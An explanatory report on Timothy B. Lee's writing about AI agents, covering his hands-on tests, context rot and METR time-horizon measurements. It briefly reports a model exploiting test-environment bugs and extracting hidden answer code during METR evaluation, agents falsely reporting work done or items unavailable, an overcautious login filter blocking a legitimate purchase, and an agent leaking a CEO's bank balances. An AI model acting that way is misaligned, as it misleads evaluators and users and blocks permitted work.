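# Timothy B. Lee on AI agents and their limits

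## Who is Timothy B. Lee, and what does he mean by an AI agent?

Timothy B. Lee is an American technology journalist who writes *Understanding AI*, a newsletter about how artificial intelligence works and how it affects the economy. In 2025 he wrote repeatedly about AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, choosing actions and reading their results. He tried the agents himself and reported where they failed. Based on those trials and on how language models handle long texts, he argues that agents are quickly changing some jobs, starting with programming, but that very long tasks will remain hard for models with the current design.

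### Career and method

Lee grew up in Minnesota and majored in computer science. In *Context rot* (2025), he recalls paying his rent in college by working as a web programmer for the University of Minnesota. He wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, from 2003 to 2005, and entered graduate school at Princeton in 2008. There he studied under the computer scientist Ed Felten and helped create RECAP, software that helps people get court documents from PACER, the US federal courts' paywalled records site. He earned his master's degree in computer science in 2010, according to *About Me*. That summer he wrote code for Google as a paid intern, according to the *Disclosure Statement* on his website.

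He began his reporting career as a student, doing paid work for the technology sites Techdirt and Ars Technica. In 2013 he joined the Washington Post, where, according to Talking Biz News, he covered copyright and patent law, telecom regulation, privacy and free speech, and edited the paper's technology blog, The Switch. He helped launch the news site Vox in 2014. He returned to Ars Technica in 2017 and left in 2021 to write newsletters full-time, first *Full Stack Economics* and then, from March 2023, *Understanding AI*.

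ChatGPT prompted the change of subject. In his launch post, *Let's learn about AI together*, Lee wrote that ChatGPT, which he first tried in December 2022, surprised him more than self-driving cars, image recognition or voice assistants had. He promised about one article a week on the technology, its law and business, and its effects on work, without trying to keep up with every announcement. He also mentioned the "limited memories and attention spans" of language models, a weakness that became central to his later writing on agents.

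Subscribers pay for Lee's newsletter, which has no outside investors and has provided more than 90 percent of his income since the start of 2024. He owns shares in Vox Media, the lidar company Ouster and Shortwave, an email startup his brother co-founded, and promises not to cover these companies while he owns the shares. His other investments are in broad index funds, so he has no direct stake in any company whose agents he reviews.

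Reason's *Understanding AI Helps Separate the Sci From the Fi*, a favorable review in a magazine Lee has contributed to, called explaining actual AI products the core of the newsletter. Lee believes nobody can truly understand a tool without using it. He also distrusts tidy test problems, because language models tend to do well on them and then struggle with messier work, so he takes his tests from his own life. When OpenAI showed an agent ordering groceries from a five-item list, Lee gave it a list of 16 items, based on the template he uses for his own shopping. To test coding agents, he chose a subject he had covered for years, crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. He asked the agents to merge a spreadsheet from Waymo with one from the US road-safety regulator and build a website for searching the result. For subjects where he lacked the expertise to judge the answers, he asked readers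 for hard questions from their own professions and let them grade the replies.

These samples, each a single shopping list or website, are too small to give a failure rate, as a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can. But they show how agents handle conditions they meet in ordinary use, such as an unfamiliar store, an awkward spreadsheet or a login that expires.

### Language models and tools

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained to predict text. It processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and writes by generating one token after another. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The user's request, any documents, and the model's own earlier output must all fit in this window during a task. By Lee's figures, context windows grew from 4,096 tokens in 2022 to a million in early 2024. A mechanism called attention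 relates each new token to the earlier ones in the window. Lee has doubts about how LLMs handle long tasks because attention works poorly as the window fills.

Two further ideas turn a text predictor into an agent. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. Lee writes in *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) that researchers had known for about three years that LLMs give better answers when told to think step by step, but that conventional models tended to get confused over a long series of steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to keep its "reasoning models" on track as they wrote out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The method worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where the training algorithm could easily check whether an answer was right. The AI researcher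 Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), observed that models trained this way develop problem-solving habits that nobody taught them directly, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations and going back over earlier attempts.

The other idea is tool use, an LLM's ability to call outside functions such as a search engine, a browser or a command line. An LLM on its own produces only text. Its developers therefore give it descriptions of the available functions and a fixed format for requesting them. When the model generates a request in that format, an ordinary program runs the function and adds the output to the context window, where the model can use it like any other text. Another of Lee's articles, *How AI agents got good at using tools* (2025), describes the first version of ChatGPT, which lacked this ability. It could give general travel advice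 but could not look up a flight. It could also write code, but users had to copy the code, run it themselves and paste the results back.

### The loop

On his blog's "ai-agents" tag page, Willison describes agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Lee uses the word in much the same sense, and one of his test cases shows each turn of the loop.

The loop begins with an instruction. Rick Wolnitzek, a retired architect who reads the newsletter, wanted a detailed building-code checklist for a 100,000-square-foot educational building, and Lee passed the request to Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent. The model's first actions were web searches and requests for pages. One of them returned the website of the International Code Council, where a paywall blocked some of the information. That result entered the context window and shaped the next action. The model's written reasoning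 proposed trying another site, perhaps a state government's. The search led to a three-page summary of the council's school standards from the Arkansas Department of Education, then to a Nevada county document on the minimum number of plumbing fixtures, a California page on school toilets and a list of recent code changes from a city in Washington state. The loop stops when the model generates a final answer instead of another action. In this case, the answer was a 15,000-word checklist that drew on 21 sources and took 28 minutes to produce. A user can also interrupt the loop, or the software can end it at a limit on time or steps.

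Nobody planned that route in advance. Lee contrasts this way of working with retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind many company chatbots, in which a system searches a store of documents, puts the best matches into the context window and has the LLM answer from them. If that search misses the right document, the answer is worse, whereas an agent can search again with different words. Lee thinks earlier models could not have kept searching like this, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have got stuck after a few searches.

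### Three kinds of agent

Lee has reviewed three kinds of agents, which differ mainly in the actions the model can take and the feedback it receives after each one.

A research agent searches for sources, reads them, and writes a report. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI says its agent runs for 5 to 30 minutes and was trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that required a browser and the programming language Python. Through that training, the model learned to plan a multi-step search and to backtrack when a line of inquiry failed. Other companies arrange the loop differently. Google released a product also named Deep Research two months before OpenAI did. It gathered documents first, with each search informing the next, and wrote only afterwards. Anthropic, in an article that Willison quoted, described a lead agent that plans the research and starts several others to search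 in parallel, each with its own context window.

A computer-use agent operates websites or programs made for people. Its tools are "click", "scroll" and "type", and after each action it receives the new state of the screen. Lee names three such agents in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* (2025). Anthropic introduced a tool in October 2024 that controls a personal computer with keyboard and mouse. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which was first based on GPT-4o and moved to the reasoning model o3 in May. The Chinese startup Manus released its agent in March 2025. To shop for Lee's groceries, Operator had to read the list from an image, open the website of his nearest Harris Teeter store, and find each product and add it to the cart. Misreading a screen during such a task matters more than a poor search does in research, because the agent's next click may change an order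 or an account.

A coding agent writes software, runs it and corrects it. Running the code shows whether it works, a check that a research agent lacks. If the code produces an error, the message goes into the context window and the agent can use it in the next attempt. When Cursor, one of the agents Lee tested, tried to use software that was not on his laptop, it switched to another tool or installed the missing one. Coding agents can also search files and open only the parts they need, so they can handle a project much larger than the context window.

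Some people take part in this loop much more than others. Some products aim at "vibe coding", in which the user makes software by prompting an agent without reading the code. Lee worked this way in his test for *What I learned trying seven coding agents*. He reported what was broken and told the agent to try again, sometimes five or ten times in a row. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are for professionals who are comfortable using a command line. Aaron Votre, a software developer whom Lee watched at work, keeps hundreds of lines of company guidelines in Claude Code's context window and adds to them whenever the agent makes a mistake. He also has the agent write a detailed plan, which he can correct before coding begins.

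### Agent Week and the "drop-in remote worker"

Lee explained this generation of products in "Agent Week", a series that ran from June 23 to June 27, 2025. He attributes them to companies combining two developments, using reinforcement learning to train models on complex, multi-step tasks and giving those models tools.

AI companies made several attempts to connect models to tools. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT users reach services such as Expedia and Instacart. That fall it replaced them with GPTs, custom chatbots that could connect to outside services, but neither caught on. Anthropic concentrated on business uses instead, and its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, helped coding products such as Cursor find customers. In November 2024 Anthropic announced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to external tools, which OpenAI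 adopted the following March and Google in April. By then reasoning models could stay on a task long enough to use such connections. Lee likens long reasoning and tools to peanut butter and jelly, and wrote that together they would let AI systems solve problems that take a human worker minutes, hours or perhaps even days.

Lee also wrote in the series about a more ambitious idea, some people's expectation that agents will become "drop-in remote workers". A person who works from home receives instructions as messages and does the job with a screen, keyboard and mouse. An agent with the same controls could in principle take over that job without the employer rebuilding any of its software, which is why Lee called Anthropic's computer-use tool a step in this direction. This is a demanding standard, because a remote worker can learn an unfamiliar program, notice a mistake before it does damage,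 and continue a project from one week to the next. An agent may write an excellent report in half an hour and still fall well short of this standard, and much of Lee's writing on agents is about that gap.

His reviews of agents in 2025 included:

- February 24: OpenAI's Deep Research, in a blind comparison with Google's Deep Research.
- June 26: the computer-use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Manus.
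- June 27: seven coding agents, namely Bolt.new, Replit, Lovable, Windsurf, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.
- July 22: *ChatGPT Agent*, on the OpenAI product of that name, which combined Deep Research with Operator and had come out five days before.

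## What happened when he gave agents real tasks?

### Deep Research, February 2025

Lee's first large test of an agent was a blind comparison of OpenAI's Deep Research and the Google product of the same name, judged by readers of his newsletter. Nineteen readers with backgrounds in law, teaching, engineering, medical research and other areas each sent him a difficult question from their own field. He sent back two reports, one from each agent, without saying which was which. The readers rated them and estimated how long a person would need to produce something as good.

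Sixteen of the 19 readers preferred OpenAI's report to Google's, Lee wrote in Understanding AI. If the two products had been equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 200 trials. Seven readers placed OpenAI's report at or near the level of an experienced professional, and a majority thought a person would need at least ten hours to match it. Four estimated a week, and nobody gave that estimate for a Google report. Lee could not tell whether Google's agent did worse because its search process was more rigid or because its underlying model was weaker.

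Rick Wolnitzek, the retired architect who had asked for a building-code checklist, called the result "better than intern work" and estimated that it would have taken six to eight hours or more to produce. Chris May, a mechanical engineer, asked how to build a hydrogen electrolysis plant. He received a 4,000-word answer in four minutes and estimated that an experienced professional would need a week to write it. An antitrust lawyer compared her 8,000-word report favorably with the work of an entry-level attorney. She wanted to use the agent at work, especially if it could search legal databases such as Westlaw, which hold more obscure rulings.

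A few readers noticed that reports left out recent events such as Donald Trump's election, although both agents could search the web. The ratings are also impressions from one judge per pair of reports, and estimating how many hours a report would take doesn't verify its facts. In an independent review, *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, Platformer was also favorable but warned that the tool still made mistakes.

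Lee called his results "hugely significant". He had doubted that reinforcement learning would carry over so well from mathematics and programming to fields such as law, architecture and medicine.

### Operator, June 2025

The computer-use agents did much worse. Lee gave Operator a picture of his 16-item grocery list and asked for the items with checkmarks. Operator added five unchecked ones (lemons, almond butter, honey, vegetable oil and olive oil), left out Cheerios, and read "(5)" after bananas as 15. After Lee corrected the list, Operator found the website of his nearest Harris Teeter without trouble and put 13 of the 16 items in the cart, but missed the pineapple, onions and pasta sauce.

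On a second attempt, the site logged the agent out partway through. After Lee logged it back in, the agent wrongly reported that some items were not available for delivery and would have to be picked up at the store. Filling the cart took more than 30 minutes and several interventions. Lee ordered the same 16 items by hand in less than four minutes.

The agents from Anthropic and Manus did even worse, according to Lee. He concluded that none of the three was close to ready for real use.

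### Seven coding agents, June 2025

A day later, Lee published his test of coding agents. He asked each one to turn the two spreadsheets of Waymo crashes into a searchable website. He acted like a novice throughout and left all the fixes to the agents.

Three of the seven agents never produced a usable site. Bolt.new stopped immediately because the spreadsheets exceeded its size limit. Replit worked for 17 minutes and reported that the website was ready, but Lee could not get it to load, even after repeatedly asking for a fix. Lovable made an attractive site but had trouble importing the data. After repeated prompting, most of the data appeared, but every entry in the date column still read "N/A".

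Windsurf had a basic working site sooner than any other agent. When Lee asked for a menu to filter crashes by severity of injury, it added the menu but could not make the filter work. OpenAI's Codex completed the task clumsily. One of the spreadsheets had dozens of columns. Other agents picked out a few important ones, such as location and date, but Codex displayed them all on a page several times wider than the browser window.

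Cursor and Claude Code produced the two best results. Cursor made several false starts, and its first site got stuck on a "loading" sign. With some coaxing it fixed the problem, then made most of the changes Lee requested on the first try. Claude Code had almost no false starts and often got new features right the first time.

In Understanding AI, Lee distinguished between coding tools that are easy to use and those that are powerful. Bolt, Lovable and Replit are made for people who cannot program, and they struggled when he asked for something ambitious. Claude Code and Codex are harder to set up but more versatile. He also found bugs that Lovable, Replit and Windsurf could not fix, regardless of the number of attempts. Novices have no way past such bugs because they cannot find the fault in the code and point the agent to it, as a programmer can.

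Another reporter described a similar experience in Scientific American. The reporter got stuck with Windsurf and Replit on problems that better coders could easily solve, while Claude Code fixed each snag after the reporter described it.

### ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent three weeks after Lee's review of Operator. It combined a text browser, a visual browser and a command line, and OpenAI had trained it to choose among them. Lee asked it to buy groceries, replace a light bulb, plan an itinerary and filter a spreadsheet. He published the results of the last two for paying subscribers only.

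With the same grocery list, the new agent correctly transcribed 15 of the 16 items, missing only the onions, and put all 15 in the cart. Operator had managed 13, and only after Lee corrected its list.

The agent's main trouble was logging in. After six minutes, ChatGPT Agent gave up on an order from the grocery chain Harris Teeter, reporting that its browser had blocked the login page for security reasons. The page is on kroger.com, because Kroger owns Harris Teeter, and according to the error message, the user had never asked to log into Kroger. Lee inferred that OpenAI had added a filter that compared each web address with the conversation and blocked those that looked unrelated. He thought this a reasonable precaution, since a malicious website might trick an agent into revealing private data or sending money to hackers, but here it blocked a legitimate purchase. Lee typed "let me log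 into the Harris Teeter website", the page loaded, he entered his password, and the agent placed the order.

The same thing happened when Lee uploaded a photo of a faulty Philips smart bulb and asked the agent for a replacement from Amazon. The filter blocked pages on the grounds that he had never asked to buy a Philips bulb or visit Amazon, though he had asked for both. The agent did eventually order the bulb.

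Lee found ChatGPT Agent "dramatically better" than Operator at grocery shopping, but nowhere near reliable enough to trust. Getting 15 of 16 items right, or about 94 percent, is less impressive than it sounds. If errors are independent, an agent with that accuracy will fill a 16-item cart without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time. To get the whole order right 95 percent of the time, it would need to handle each item correctly 99.7 percent of the time.

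### Why computer use seemed a dead end

Lee had two objections to computer-use agents and expected only one to last. The one he thought was temporary was that agents were slow and made mistakes. In June he wrote that companies would fix these flaws, and in July he expected the remaining problems with grocery orders to disappear within months.

Lee's lasting objection was that even a flawless agent would do little for its user. It would lack information about unwritten preferences, such as which brand of peanut butter to buy or whether to choose a generic product to save a dollar. A shopper could put all of this in the prompt, but Lee expected most people to find it easier to pick the items themselves. He also expected grocery websites and apps such as Instacart to add their own AI features, which would make ordinary ordering faster and leave even less for an outside agent to do.

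Lee acknowledged that coding agents need precise instructions too. In June 2026 he compared working with language models to managing employees (quoted in Willison, 2026). But the benefit of writing the instructions is much larger in programming. With a few paragraphs of English, Lee got a searchable website that a novice could not have built, while a careful grocery prompt saves at most four minutes. Although coding agents had failures in his test, Lee thought they already made programmers significantly more productive and would keep improving. They have improved a good deal since. In February 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy's view that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

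Lee's argument about preferences is weaker than it looks, because a shop's order history contains much of what he says an agent cannot know, including the brand of peanut butter. An agent that could read and remember past orders would need fewer instructions each time. Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, used almost the same grocery example in *Computer Use* (2025). Su treats unstated preferences as a research problem that calls for better memory systems, since those of 2025 were far less sophisticated than human memory.

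Su also disagrees with Lee about which tasks agents are most useful for, though his essay does not mention Lee. He thinks computer-use agents will be most valuable for tasks that people never get round to because they are tedious, such as claiming small refunds, appealing insurance decisions and repairing dead links. Lee's comparison with the four minutes a task takes by hand does not apply to these, because nobody would do them without an agent. An agent that takes half an hour to recover a $30 refund may still be worth using if nobody has to watch it. Lee's prediction that shops will add their own AI is also less relevant to these tasks, because a company that would gladly make buying easier, as a grocer would, has little reason to help customers claim refunds or cancel subscriptions.

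The two largely agreed on reliability. Su described ChatGPT Agent as slow, unreliable and too expensive. He wrote that many uses require an agent to complete at least 95 percent of tasks from start to finish. In 2025, agents completed about 30 to 60 percent of tasks on academic benchmarks, including OSWorld, which sets open-ended tasks in real computer environments. Most of the benchmark tasks were simpler than what users would want. Su attributed the difficulty partly to the variety of websites. Some require a login before checkout, others let the customer pay first, and an agent often discovers a site's rules only by breaking them. He therefore recommended starting with tedious tasks in which a mistake does little harm.

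Lee and Su disagree partly because they define their terms differently. Lee's "computer-use agents" operate a screen with clicks and keystrokes. Su's term covers any system that acts on a computer for a user, including through commands, files and direct connections to other software. An agent that succeeds without operating the screen therefore supports Su's optimism but doesn't contradict Lee's narrower verdict.

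### Later agents

At the end of 2025, independent tests still found the weaknesses Lee had described. Reporters for Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren't Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025) spent a month trying AI browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and found occasional bugs and failures on some seemingly simple requests. On the benchmark of everyday consumer tasks in *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.4 percent on food but only 28.1 percent on shopping. The models could search the web but did not operate a store's website, so awkward buttons and blocked logins cannot explain the low shopping score.

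Performance improved quickly in 2026. In March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat human performance on desktop tasks, according to Alex's *GPT-5.4 beat human performance on desktop tasks and missed a question*, which summarizes one tester's comparison of leading models. The model also missed a question that a child would have answered correctly. Beating people on a benchmark is a major advance on the 2025 scores, but it does not guarantee the consistency a user needs before letting an agent use a credit card unsupervised.

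Some users' experiences fit Su's argument well. Later in 2026 the newsletter AI For Humans reported that ChatGPT's improved computer use could do "the most frustrating, boring stuff" well. *Claude Code #4*, a roundup of what people were doing with Anthropic's agents, included a user who canceled all his recurring Amazon orders through Claude for Chrome, which works in the browser. Another user objected that a dedicated browser extension would do this more efficiently and have a better interface, which is close to Lee's view of agents as a clumsy way to use a website. *Claude Code #4* answered that a general agent saves people from finding and installing a new tool for a one-time job.

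More independent agents brought larger rewards and larger risks. OpenClaw, an open-source agent first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, drew attention in early 2026 as an assistant that could work around the clock. One user had it buy a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. Willison, who described the purchase, found it hard to ignore the value people were getting but had not dared to install the software himself. In Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Casey Newton, who had tried the agent, called its promise a mirage and said it was unsafe without serious technical expertise and oversight. The problem persisted into October, when a news digest from Bowdoin (2026), a college in Maine, noted that users found personal agents such as Meta's Muse useful but unpredictable. One agent had posted a startup chief executive's bank balances.

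Whether ordinary shoppers want such help is harder to judge. Stathopoulos and Smith (December 2026), in *This Week in AI*, described autonomous agents as entering everyday commerce. If Lee meant that the whole idea would fade away, this is evidence against him. But agents can enter commerce without many customers choosing them over an ordinary checkout page, and some of them may be the shops' own AI features that Lee predicted.

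### Lee's later tests

Between June and July 2025, Lee came to see that computer-use agents were becoming reliable faster than his first test had suggested, but he still doubted that people would find them useful for shopping.

By January 2026, Lee was writing about a different way to build an agent for non-programmers. In *How shifting risk to users makes Claude Code more powerful* (Lee, 2026), he described Claude Code as a general-purpose agent despite its name. His example was the writer Matt Yglesias, who downloaded the General Social Survey, a large set of US opinion data, and asked Claude questions about it. Claude wrote and ran scripts to find the answers. Anthropic had just released Cowork, a version of Claude Code that looks like an ordinary chatbot. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), users give Cowork access to a folder, and it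 plans its work and reads, edits and creates files there. Lee distinguishes these agents from web chatbots by their philosophy about risk and responsibility. Both agents work through code and files, so he can be interested in them and still doubt agents that click through websites.

In June 2026 he returned to image reading, a skill that those agents depend on. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many visual problems that had defeated the best models a year earlier, though Lee still rated their geometric reasoning on a par with young children's. Operator's first mistakes, the unchecked items and the 15 bananas, came from misreading images, so newer models should make fewer of them. Neither that article's free text nor the posts that Understanding AI (2026) listed from June to early August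 include a newer test of an agent on a shopping site, so the July 2025 review remains his latest known one.

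## Why does he expect long tasks to remain hard for agents?

In an article on context rot published on November 10, 2025, Lee wrote that he suspected the attention mechanism would "relatively soon" limit growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete. Longer tasks put more tokens in the context window, and as the window fills, attention takes more computation and the model's answers become less accurate. The article begins with a chart by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Time horizons had been growing exponentially, and Lee accepted that the trend would continue for a while. But he concluded that LLMs might need a fundamentally different design to reason well over much longer contexts.

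Cost and accuracy are separate problems. A company could afford an enormous context window and still find that its model used the window badly.

### The cost of attention

Because attention compares each new token with every earlier one, the thousandth token needs about ten times as many comparisons as the hundredth. For a text of n tokens, the total is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2.

A text of 1,000 tokens requires 499,500 comparisons and one of 10,000 tokens requires 49,995,000, so ten times as many tokens require about 100 times as much computing power.

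Lee compares attention to a mistake he made as a student programmer. He built a web application on a database, and it worked well in testing but became extremely slow with real data. A more experienced colleague asked whether he had added an index. Without an index, a database has to scan all its records to find the right one, just as a reader looking for the first mention of Abraham Lincoln in a history book with no index has to scan every page. Attention likewise goes through everything in the context window for each new token. Lee wrote that good programmers try to avoid such algorithms, but that nobody had found a viable alternative to attention.

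AI companies responded by developing more efficient attention algorithms, such as FlashAttention, and building data centers suited to the work. These measures reduce the resources each comparison takes, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the context length.

The analogy applies only to text inside the window. A coding agent's file search already serves as something like an index, outside the model.

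### Context rot

Context rot is the decline in a model's performance as its context window fills. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News coined the phrase in June 2025, and the startup Chroma published a widely read study of it in July. In a September blog post that Lee quotes, Anthropic researchers described an "attention budget" that each new token uses up. Every token can attend to every other, so the number of relationships between tokens grows much faster than the text, and the model gets worse at capturing them.

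Lee's evidence comes mainly from needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a tester hides a sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. Greg Kamradt ran one of the first in November 2023, on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Both did worse as the document grew, especially when the sentence was in the middle. AI companies worked on the problem, and by March 2024 Claude 3 did much better.

In February 2025 researchers at Adobe published a harder version. Their hidden sentence was of the kind "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question was which character had been to Dresden. The sentence doesn't contain the word "Dresden", so the model has to know that the opera house is there. Leading models usually answered correctly when the prompt was short. With a prompt of 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell sharply:

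| Model | Short prompt | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82% | 22% |

The researchers also asked which character had been to the state of Saxony. Answering takes two steps, linking the opera house to Dresden and Dresden to Saxony, and accuracy fell further. Lee inferred that context rot is worse for more complex tasks. Work that takes a person days or weeks is far more complex than a question about Yuki, so he expected context rot to affect it more.

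These results are striking because a window of 32,000 tokens is small by the standards of 2025. But newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the results don't show how steeply accuracy falls in the models of late 2026. Kamradt's test is another reason for caution, because within four months developers had largely fixed the weakness it exposed. Lee's better evidence is that the problem returned as soon as the questions became harder. He also acknowledged that nobody knows exactly why context rot happens.

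Such tests are less clearly a good guide to long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that searching for needles in a haystack of 10 million words would not count as a long task, because many people or many copies of a model could each search a part. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Splitting up the text doesn't help much with this kind of work, so if context rot limits agents, it should limit them here.

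### Larger windows and context engineering

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been more optimistic in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He saw no reason why the company couldn't offer a context of 100 million words, which he said was roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Lee believed Anthropic could build such a model, though using it might be "stupendously expensive". Going from one million tokens to 100 million would multiply the comparisons by about 10,000.

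Lee also thought the target was too low. The average adult speaks about 15,000 words a day, or about 400 million in a lifetime, and presumably hears a similar number. Adding reading, images, sounds and other sensations, he guessed that a lifetime's experience would come to well over a billion tokens. His more important objection was about accuracy, because models did not make effective use of the million-token windows they already had, and a larger window would not change that.

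Context engineering takes the opposite approach and removes unneeded tokens from the window. In compaction, for example, software replaces the earlier part of a session with a shorter version, which leaves most of the window free for the agent to continue. This helps with accuracy and also reduces computation, since ten separate windows of 100,000 tokens need about a tenth as many comparisons as one window of a million.

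Lee suspected that these techniques could only mitigate the problem. His view is most plausible for tasks like METR's debugging example, because a summary has to leave things out and nobody can be sure in advance which failed attempt will matter later. How much is lost also depends on how well the model chooses what to keep, and developers might be able to train that skill. A reader commenting on the essay *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* argued that reinforcement learning had used tasks that fit inside one context window, so models had not needed to learn the equivalent of taking notes.

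In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, published at the end of 2025, Lee's colleague Kai Williams forecast with 80 percent confidence that the context windows of leading general-purpose models would stay around one million tokens, citing Lee's article in support. Google had reached one million tokens in February 2024 and later two million, but then went back to one million. GPT-5.2's window of 400,000 tokens was smaller than that of the earlier GPT-4.1. Williams added that smaller windows were cheaper and, for most tasks, just as effective.

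The forecast covers all of 2026, and even if it comes true, it will be weak evidence for Lee's argument. In the comments, one of the guest forecasters agreed with Williams for a different reason, saying that companies gained more from managing contexts with tools such as Claude Code's automatic compaction. Context windows could therefore stay the same size because attention works badly over long texts, or because agents no longer need larger windows.

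### METR's time horizons since the article

Time horizons test Lee's argument more directly, since he began with them. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these estimates from METR's data, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the longer horizon:

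| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 0.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The more precise figure for Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes. The intervals for the later models are wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20 hours.

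Cheating also made measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

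In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results with a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models went from tasks of about five hours to tasks of about 40 hours in a year, which is three doublings.

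This was faster than Lee or many specialists had expected. In April 2026 he calculated that agents could complete 40-hour tasks some time in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a January forecast that put the median horizon for the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought the forecast much too conservative.

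The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, since many of those times are based on a few attempts or on guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much larger advance than going from three minutes to 30. The recent doublings were all above 30 minutes, and progress did not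 slow there.

Lee gave no date for the limit he expected, so these results don't refute him. But he thought LLMs would struggle with work that takes people days, and they now often succeed at such work when it is a well-defined software task. One reason may be that human time is a poor measure of how much context a task needs. METR notes that agents usually take fewer actions than people do, often writing code in one go and looking up less. Context management may also work better than Lee supposed. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* mentions 16-hour tasks that run to tens of millions of tokens, more than an agent with a million-token window can hold at once.

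### Accumulating errors

Long tasks could also be hard simply because they offer more chances to fail, as the 16-item grocery order did. An agent that gets each item right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, has about a 44 percent chance of getting all 16 items right, but only an 8 percent chance with 50 items. This example is not Lee's, and it doesn't involve attention, since the last item is no harder than the first.

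The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If agents make errors at a constant rate, halving that rate doubles the time horizon, and the architecture need not stop the trend. Progress from five hours to 40 would mean that models had cut their error rate to an eighth. If context rot is the main problem, the error rate should rise as the context window fills, and each further doubling should be harder than the last.

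METR's data don't fit a constant error rate well. If the rate were constant, a model's 80 percent horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. That would give Opus 4.6 an 80 percent horizon of almost four hours, but the measured figure is 1.2 hours. METR also found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors were independent, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Something other than length, such as the knowledge a task requires, must explain much of the difference in success between tasks.

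*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* accepts accumulating errors as part of the explanation but reports that agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on. This also seems to count against context rot, which should raise the rate. However, the agents still working after many steps are mostly those with tasks that suit them, so the average rate could fall even if each agent became less reliable over time.

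An agent's mistakes also stay in its context window, and a model trained to continue text may treat them as a pattern to follow. If so, removing old mistakes could help even when the window has plenty of room left. The essay's other explanations are that long tasks demand more judgment, more specialized knowledge, and better management of time and resources. Agents often persist with a failing approach when they should try another.

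### Length and ease of checking

Lee also noted in his April 2026 article that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, unlike many real projects. Real projects depend on other people, their goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. He expected these complications to matter more as tasks stretched to weeks or months.

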